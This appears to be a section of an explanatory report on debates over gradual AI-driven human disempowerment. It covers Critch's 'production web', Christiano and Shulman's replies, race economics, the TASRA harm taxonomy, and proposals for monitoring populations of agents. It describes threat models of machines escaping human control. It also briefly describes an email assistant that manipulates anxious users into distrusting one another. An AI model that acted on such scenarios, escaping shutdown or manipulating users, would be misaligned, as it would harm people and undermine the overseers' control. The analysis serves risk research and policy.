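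Christiano told Critch that every machine in this story is misaligned. Each one looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, whether or not those plans give people what they want. But the story also depends on competition. For a long time people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that each story depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if either alignment or coordination were much better. Critch agreed, so he accepts that good enough alignment would prevent the production web, but he doubts that competitors would maintain it.

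### What it costs to protect people

Critch's second premise is that actors who only try to gain resources tend to beat actors who also want other things, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this effect was real but far too slow to matter.

Christiano's example uses savings rates, the share of income that an actor reinvests instead of spending on things like human welfare. He wrote that if the average rate is 99% and one actor saves only 95%, that actor's share of the world economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

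A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If each actor's wealth grows at a rate proportional to its savings rate, and the economy grows by a factor of G, then an actor with savings rate s has its share multiplied by

G^(s/s_avg − 1)

where s_avg is the average savings rate. With Christiano's numbers the exponent is about −0.04 and the result is 0.69, a loss of 31%. The table shows how the result changes if protecting people costs more.

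| Savings rate | Final share of the economy, as a multiple of the original share | Growth in the actor's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 0.43 | 4,300-fold |
| 75% | 0.11 | 1,100-fold |
| 50% | 0.01 | 100-fold |

An actor that spends 5% of its income on protecting people keeps most of its influence, while one that spends half loses almost all of it, even though it becomes a hundred times richer. The second premise therefore depends on how much that protection costs.

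Christiano thinks the cost is extremely low, and noted that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers. He did not find it plausible that keeping the environment habitable will become very expensive relative to GDP. The fragility argument in the 2020 report gives some reason to take that possibility more seriously, because if machine industry damages the air and water people need, protecting people means giving up some of that industry as well as paying for their food and housing. Neither Christiano nor Critch estimated how much industry would have to be given up.

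Critch accepted that ignoring human values gives only a tiny advantage in the long run, but thought it could give a larger one early on. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture within A, called A′, begins to put efficiency first. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. A′ makes A more productive, for example by creating fully automated companies, until A threatens to dominate B. By then A's leaders have too little power to suppress A′, and B lets a similar subculture grow so that B can keep up. The AI systems in this example do what the members of A′ want, but A′ does not care enough about keeping humanity alive.

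Christiano asked why A′ would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. Critch replied that B would often find it easiest to gain influence by copying A′ or investing in it. He also cited a suggestion by the writer Wei Dai that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed values. If so, the parts of each culture that maximize production might cooperate with one another better than the cultures themselves do.

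Christiano wanted a concrete case. He asked why, if the United States and China both make widgets, their widget industries would cooperate better than the two countries would. He argued that an American firm that gave its knowledge to Chinese rivals would lose money and be eliminated by competition. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. That is possible, but companies that care about people could make the same deal, so it gives no advantage to those that don't. Critch said he would try to clear up the confusion in a new post, but he did not provide the mechanism Christiano had asked for in this part of the exchange.

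### Could the competitors agree to stop?

Even if neglecting people gives a large advantage, competitors could agree not to do it. Shulman thought a few governments could enforce such an agreement. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for more than $40 trillion of the roughly $130 trillion world economy, and China for more than $14 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another.

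Shulman argued that honest AI advisers would tell leaders that an unregulated race would kill them along with everyone else. Leaders would then have the same kind of motive that has kept them from nuclear war, which is much stronger than their motive to limit climate change. He allowed for an exception if AI lets small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers can stop them. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, but probably wouldn't.

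Critch's boards fail to reach a deal partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but governments can change that law. His stronger reply to Shulman is the example of A′, in which the danger grows too gradually for leaders to respond. For that to happen, their advisers must either miss the trend or fail to convince them.

Another commenter described a version of Flash War in which military AI systems give honest but wrong advice. They recommend automatic threats of retaliation because they are poor at bargaining, and their governments overestimate them because they do well at other tasks. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems that could not forecast the risk. The commenter was less sure, pointing out that governments have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before.

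Kosoy also suggested that AI systems aligned with their individual owners could design the cooperative systems Critch wants. Another reader asked why the automated chief executives would not warn their boards and start negotiating with other companies. Better negotiators might well find deals people would miss, but they would still need the authority to make them, and antitrust law could apply even if software negotiated the deal.

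Shulman was more doubtful about voluntary pauses. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he argued that a pause does much more good later in AI development, and that pausing early might use up the chance to pause then. He also discussed how trustworthy AI advisers could have helped governments avoid the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Critch's estimates in 2021 and 2024

In the 2021 discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, at some point this century, two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology until everyone died. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3% at most. Both estimates were well below those he had held about three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss the risks more openly and governments were putting pressure on technology companies.

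By 2024 Critch was much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and die out as a result, and a separate 50% chance of extinction through "industrial dehumanization". That left a 15% chance of survival. He put 80% of the industrial risk between 2030 and 2040, which is 40 percentage points, although he gave the figure as 44 when he quoted this passage in the comments.

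Critch's overall pessimism clearly increased, but his earlier and later estimates cover different outcomes, so we can't read them as a simple rise from 3% to 35% and from 10% to 50%. The 35% covers more than a unipolar takeover, because the first AGI systems could escape control without any one of them taking over the world. The 10% was a minimum and applied only to extinction that nobody chose, whereas industrial dehumanization includes extinction that some people accept. The estimates are also personal judgements that he did not derive from a model.

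In industrial dehumanization, industries that serve machines, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, grow until they can sustain an economy without people. Industries that serve only people, such as healthcare, farming and education, shrink. Critch expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate this process and gain power from it until they die too.

Critch uses the term "successionism" for acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some successionists may dislike humanity, some may regard AI systems as its children, and others may care more about their own short-term goals. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch guesses that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. Such conversations are weak evidence of what people would do if extinction were approaching.

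Successionism avoids Christiano's objection to the first premise. A successionist's AI system can be perfectly aligned with its owner and still help end humanity, because the owner doesn't mind. But successionism makes the third premise harder to defend, since most people would want to stop the process. One commenter argued this, noting that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power.

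The savings model shows what a minority would need to overtake everyone else. Suppose successionists start with 10% of the world's wealth, save 99% of their income and become 10,000 times richer. They end up with about 14% of the wealth if everyone else saves 95%, and about 91% if everyone else saves 50%. Successionists could also do great harm through war or pollution without owning most of the economy.

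### What should one more researcher work on?

Critch thought the next capable researcher who cares about extinction would do more good by working on how AI-assisted companies and countries can bargain with and govern one another than by working on alignment, because companies will spend heavily on making AI systems do what they want. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to control their own systems. He did not want Christiano to stop working on alignment.

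Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment in 2021, so each new researcher made a large proportional difference. He argued that a field can't grow quickly, and that AI might advance too fast for companies to solve the problem at the last minute. Companies may also be satisfied with systems that merely appear to work well, as the board is in Critch's example. Christiano supported work on coordination, but expected more from improving existing human institutions than from the technical research on groups of AI agents that Critch favoured. Shulman was sceptical of that research too, because well-aligned AI systems could do it once they were capable enough.

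Whether the work can wait depends on when companies hand over control to their AI systems. If they do so before the systems are good at designing agreements, people will need to have worked out some of the answers themselves. Shah guessed that one more technical researcher should choose alignment, but thought it mattered more which problem interested that person. Critch enthusiastically agreed that interest mattered more.

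By 2024 Critch thought that loss of control had become more urgent but much less neglected. He was spending one to one and a half days a week on it. He had also co-founded a company that uses AI to help patients research their health and prepare for medical appointments. He hopes that profitable industries that depend on living people will lobby to keep people alive. One reader asked how such industries could keep their political influence if humans lost economic and military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people must keep some of that power to survive.

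## Harm for which no one is accountable: the 2023 taxonomy

To prevent the production web, a government needs to know whose behaviour to change, regardless of whether misalignment or competition is more to blame. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell sort harms from AI by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they meant to cause it.

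The method comes from fault-tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have thought of every way a system can fail. An engineer starts with the outcome to avoid, asks a question that divides it into cases, and then divides those cases with further questions. If the answers to each question cover every possibility, the final categories do too. Critch and Russell start with harm to a whole society from AI technology and use five questions to divide it into six types.

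| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1: diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms interact and crash the stock market |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2: bigger than expected | A company generates hate speech to test a filter, and the text leaks |
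| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | 3: worse than expected | An email assistant learns that anxious users accept more of its suggestions, and slowly makes people distrust each other |
| Did they intend harm? | 4: willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system running although employees warn that it harms users |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5: criminal weaponization | Criminals convert delivery drones to carry explosives |
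| (Yes to all five) | 6: state weaponization | Armies use drones for mass killing |

The taxonomy begins by asking about a unified group, which is a change for Russell. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* used one human and one machine as a model for humanity and all its machines. Critch and Russell now write that this model "is not enough", because people can be harmed when many systems interact or when well-aligned ones are misused. They similarly criticize an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention, since there may be no such intention when several systems with different objectives interact.

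### How harm can arise without an author

Critch and Russell's real-world example of Type 1 is the flash crash of May 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, but that might not be possible with more powerful and widespread systems.

The crash is a less clear case of missing responsibility than this account suggests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, describes algorithmic trading only as a contributor. US regulators traced much of the selling to one fund's very large automated order. Prosecutors later said that Navinder Sarao, a British trader, had helped cause the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded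 guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Still, the fund and Sarao could not have done so much damage if other firms' programs had reacted differently.

In a fictional example, "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about a person from public or purchasable information. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Courts and regulators try to ban this on privacy grounds but struggle because the information is public. Innocent people who resemble past offenders then cannot find work, and some steal to meet their basic needs. Police use the algorithm too, and since unemployment predicts property crime, it directs them toward unemployed people. News of the arrests spreads on social media, and the algorithm uses it to rate the same people as even more likely to be arrested.

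Every employer and police force in the story has an understandable reason for using the algorithm, and together they create the crime it predicts. The victims are only part of society, but Critch and Russell think everyone could lose power in a similar way. They compare a future AI industry to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find hard to regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with the regulators. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and so have to protect the trees.

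They reduce the production web to four steps: useful AI spreads, competition moves control to machines, people fail to agree to slow down, and the automated companies, now able to supply one another, have no economic reason to protect people. The last step covers only economic reasons. An owner's instructions or a law could supply another reason, and Christiano and Shulman expected both to keep working.

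### Three remedies for two different failures

Critch and Russell propose that governments regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. Small amounts of lead in food can cause mental illness over many years without people noticing the lead as they eat, so they depend on an agency to test food. Critch and Russell add that if only some places adopt such rules, harmful algorithms may run elsewhere.

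They also want one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms interact worldwide and assess whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the "algorithmic economy". Companies might start by reporting their use of computing and communications, as they already do for money and controlled substances. Interpreting these reports would require a new technical discipline that combines control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. Researchers could begin with simplified models of an algorithm's social setting, perhaps adapting the diagrams that software engineers use to document IT systems.

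Auditing companies one by one would not be enough, because a harmful pattern can come from interactions that no company is responsible for preventing or even able to notice. In Self-Fulfilling Pessimism, an auditor who visited one employer would find a screening tool whose predictions came true, and did so more often as the cycle got worse.

Critch and Russell compare Type 1 to a tragedy of the commons, and elsewhere describe the danger as negative externalities for society. As the ten-firm example showed, these are different failures and need different remedies. If competitors are harming one another, they need someone to enforce an agreement and a way to detect cheating, which a worldwide monitor could provide. If they profit while outsiders are harmed, helping them agree may only help them collude. A better remedy is a regulator that can refuse permission, as with food and drugs, or a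 court that can award damages.

Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations are a real case of competitors profiting at outsiders' expense. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the algorithms came in, although the algorithms could not communicate explicitly. Drivers paid the higher prices, so the sellers had no reason to complain.

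*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) separates the two failures mathematically. In its model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. An unsafe product may cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the damage. Whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market, so both may release early even when they would earn more in total by waiting.

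In this model, liability can align the firms' joint interests with society's. The share of the damage that a firm pays for has to equal its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus its customers' benefit. For example, if customers gain 12 from a safe product and the firm earns 4, the firm receives a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay for 25 of every 100 in damage rather than all of it.

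Liability of this kind does not stop the firms from racing each other. To address the race, Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of being first and making the firms' technologies less alike. They see a case for direct, risk-based regulation, such as the EU AI Act, if governments cannot do this. Their model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, which makes it a poor guide to extinction. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction either, so rules to prevent one need to apply before release.

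### Does competition make AI less safe?

Competition often makes products safer. Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety because buyers will pay for it. If AI endangered only the people who bought it, companies would have the same reason to make it safe. On this view, competition is harmless in itself, and the problem is harm to third parties, whom sellers don't need to please.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) partly supports this. It argues that fierce competition should bring considerable investment in safety for many types of AI accident, but that companies neglect research on unlikely catastrophes.

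But a race can reduce safety even if all the danger falls on the competitors. Anything that improves one company's chance of winning reduces the others' chances, so each may accept more danger to itself to keep up. All of them might prefer a slower race with the same odds of winning. Harm to outsiders makes the problem worse and takes away the competitors' own reason to fix it.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race with both kinds of harm. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. The winner gets a very large prize, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

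When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. The expected value of achieving AGI falls to zero at a critical market size and is negative above it, but firms in those larger markets still race.

To see why, suppose the winner gains 10 if AGI is safe, and every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

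| Chance of catastrophe | Firm's expected payoff if it wins | If a rival wins | If nobody builds AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| 33.3% | 0 | −6.7 | 0 |
| 50% | −5 | −10 | 0 |

At 50%, a firm expects to lose 5 if it wins and 10 if a rival wins. Its loss from the catastrophe is the same in either case, so that loss cancels out and only the prize makes a difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same cancellation in another model of an AGI race.

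The remedy depends on the level of risk in the table. At a 50% risk, every firm would gain from a binding ban on AGI. At 10%, two evenly matched firms would each have an expected payoff of 2.5, so they would reject a ban, even though everyone else would bear the same 10% risk. In that case, the restraint would have to come from outside the industry.

The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the three economists work, suggests that the model helps explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the race (UChicago Harris, 2026). Common rules would let them slow down without losing to a rival. A firm that could credibly commit to caution might also get its competitors to slow down.

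Limits on computing power are a less reliable remedy. In the model, extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, they can make AGI safer because each firm can do more work on safety. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The economists also find merit in a public AI project that puts safety first.

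The advice to limit the number of firms depends heavily on the model. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are enough to create the danger, but that adding more makes the players less reckless. Whether a level of activity is an equilibrium in that model depends only on the most reckless player, so a regulator who relied on it would worry more about which companies were racing than about how many.

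### Testing the six types

Critch and Russell admit that a taxonomy can cover every case without being useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover them all but teach us nothing. To be useful, their taxonomy has to reveal new risks or point to helpful interventions, and Type 1 reveals risks that someone looking for a culprit would miss. But they also describe Type 1 as a "hedge" in case Types 2 to 6 leave something out, and a category that takes in whatever is left over cannot have a single remedy.

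The boundary of Type 1 is also vague. The question in the decision tree is whether a group is "primarily accountable" for *creating* the technology, while the description of Type 1 refers to its "creation or use". In the paper's own example, Self-Fulfilling Pessimism, one group of scientists created the algorithm, so a literal answer to the question would put the story in Type 2 or 3. It belongs in Type 1 only because many employers and police forces share responsibility for how they use the algorithm.

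A recent case shows why this choice matters. In November 2026 an internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down, and *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reported three days of trouble. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organizations were rushing to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did not come back up as expected after this patching. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month. But *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the government said there was no indication of a link between the outages, and that Microsoft said AI had not caused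 its own.

The failure of one agency's network hardly counts as harm to a whole society. But suppose hurried patches had shut down thousands of hospitals and banks. AI developers built the tools that researchers used to find the flaws, programmers wrote the fixes, and each hospital and bank installed them. No unified group would be primarily accountable for the shutdown, so it would be Type 1, even though each hospital would clearly be accountable for maintaining its own computers. Officials who classified the disaster as Type 1 would know to look at the whole chain, but they would still have to study the patching itself to learn whether the answer was more testing, more time or spare systems.

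*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses different questions from the 2023 taxonomy and covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. It classifies them by whether they resulted from an intent to kill and, if so, whether states, other institutions, individuals or AI systems had that intent. This gives five categories, and any scenario goes into the first one that fits.

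The 2025 taxonomy's unintentional scenario resembles the production web, except that robots gain legal rights and the vote. Humans become a poor minority, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. Many people in the story accept this as an unavoidable side effect of progress. Critch and Russell would have to classify the scenario as either diffusion of responsibility or willful indifference, whereas the 2025 taxonomy puts both under "unintentional".

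The two classifications differ more importantly on war. In one scenario, rival states program their drones to attack whenever an enemy crosses certain lines, and small violations escalate until almost everyone is dead. Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional killing by states, because the states meant to kill *someone*, even though no government wanted extinction. Under the 2023 questions, it might be Type 1, since the two enemies are not a unified group. That would draw attention to the standoff between them, which Critch thought most needed to change in Flash War. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions, because most of the solutions they know of raise political questions about who should hold the power to prevent such events.

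The AI Risk Repository, a database MIT researchers launched in 2024, uses *TASRA* as one of its sources. It lists the six types alongside hundreds of risks from other classifications, and codes each entry by whether humans or AI cause the risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it arises before or after deployment. These codes don't cover Critch and Russell's first question, whether the people responsible form a unified group, but the repository includes competitive dynamics and multi-agent risks in a separate list of topics.

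### Who watches the whole system?

Since 2023, three US states have passed laws that cover the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

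All three laws bind developers individually, an approach Critch and Russell considered necessary but insufficient. A developer could comply fully while other companies' agents, running on its models, together pushed up prices or drained a shared resource. The incident reports give officials some information about incidents across developers, and from 2027 California has to publish an anonymized summary every year. But the reports cover incidents that individual developers noticed, and Type 1 includes harm that no developer could notice.

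The Australian report deals directly with that gap. Reid and colleagues distinguish AI agents that belong to one organization, agents from several organizations that accept common rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. Under common rules, the operator of a marketplace could watch for prices that move together, delay transactions so people have time to react, and suspend trading automatically, as stock exchanges do. It could also require participants to test their agents together before using them.

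Nobody can do this on the open internet. Reid and colleagues write that the infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents there does not yet exist. No single operator can stop a failure that spreads across platforms, and it is unclear whether the law would protect one that tried. Often nobody knows whose agents they are. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring and emergency stops will be much cheaper to build now than after such populations have grown.

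The report presents these as possible controls. It makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to anything. It also does not cover the gradual loss of human control that comes from many separately reasonable decisions to replace people with agents, although Reid and colleagues note that market forces do little to prevent it. Critch and Russell wanted an institution to watch for this development above all others.
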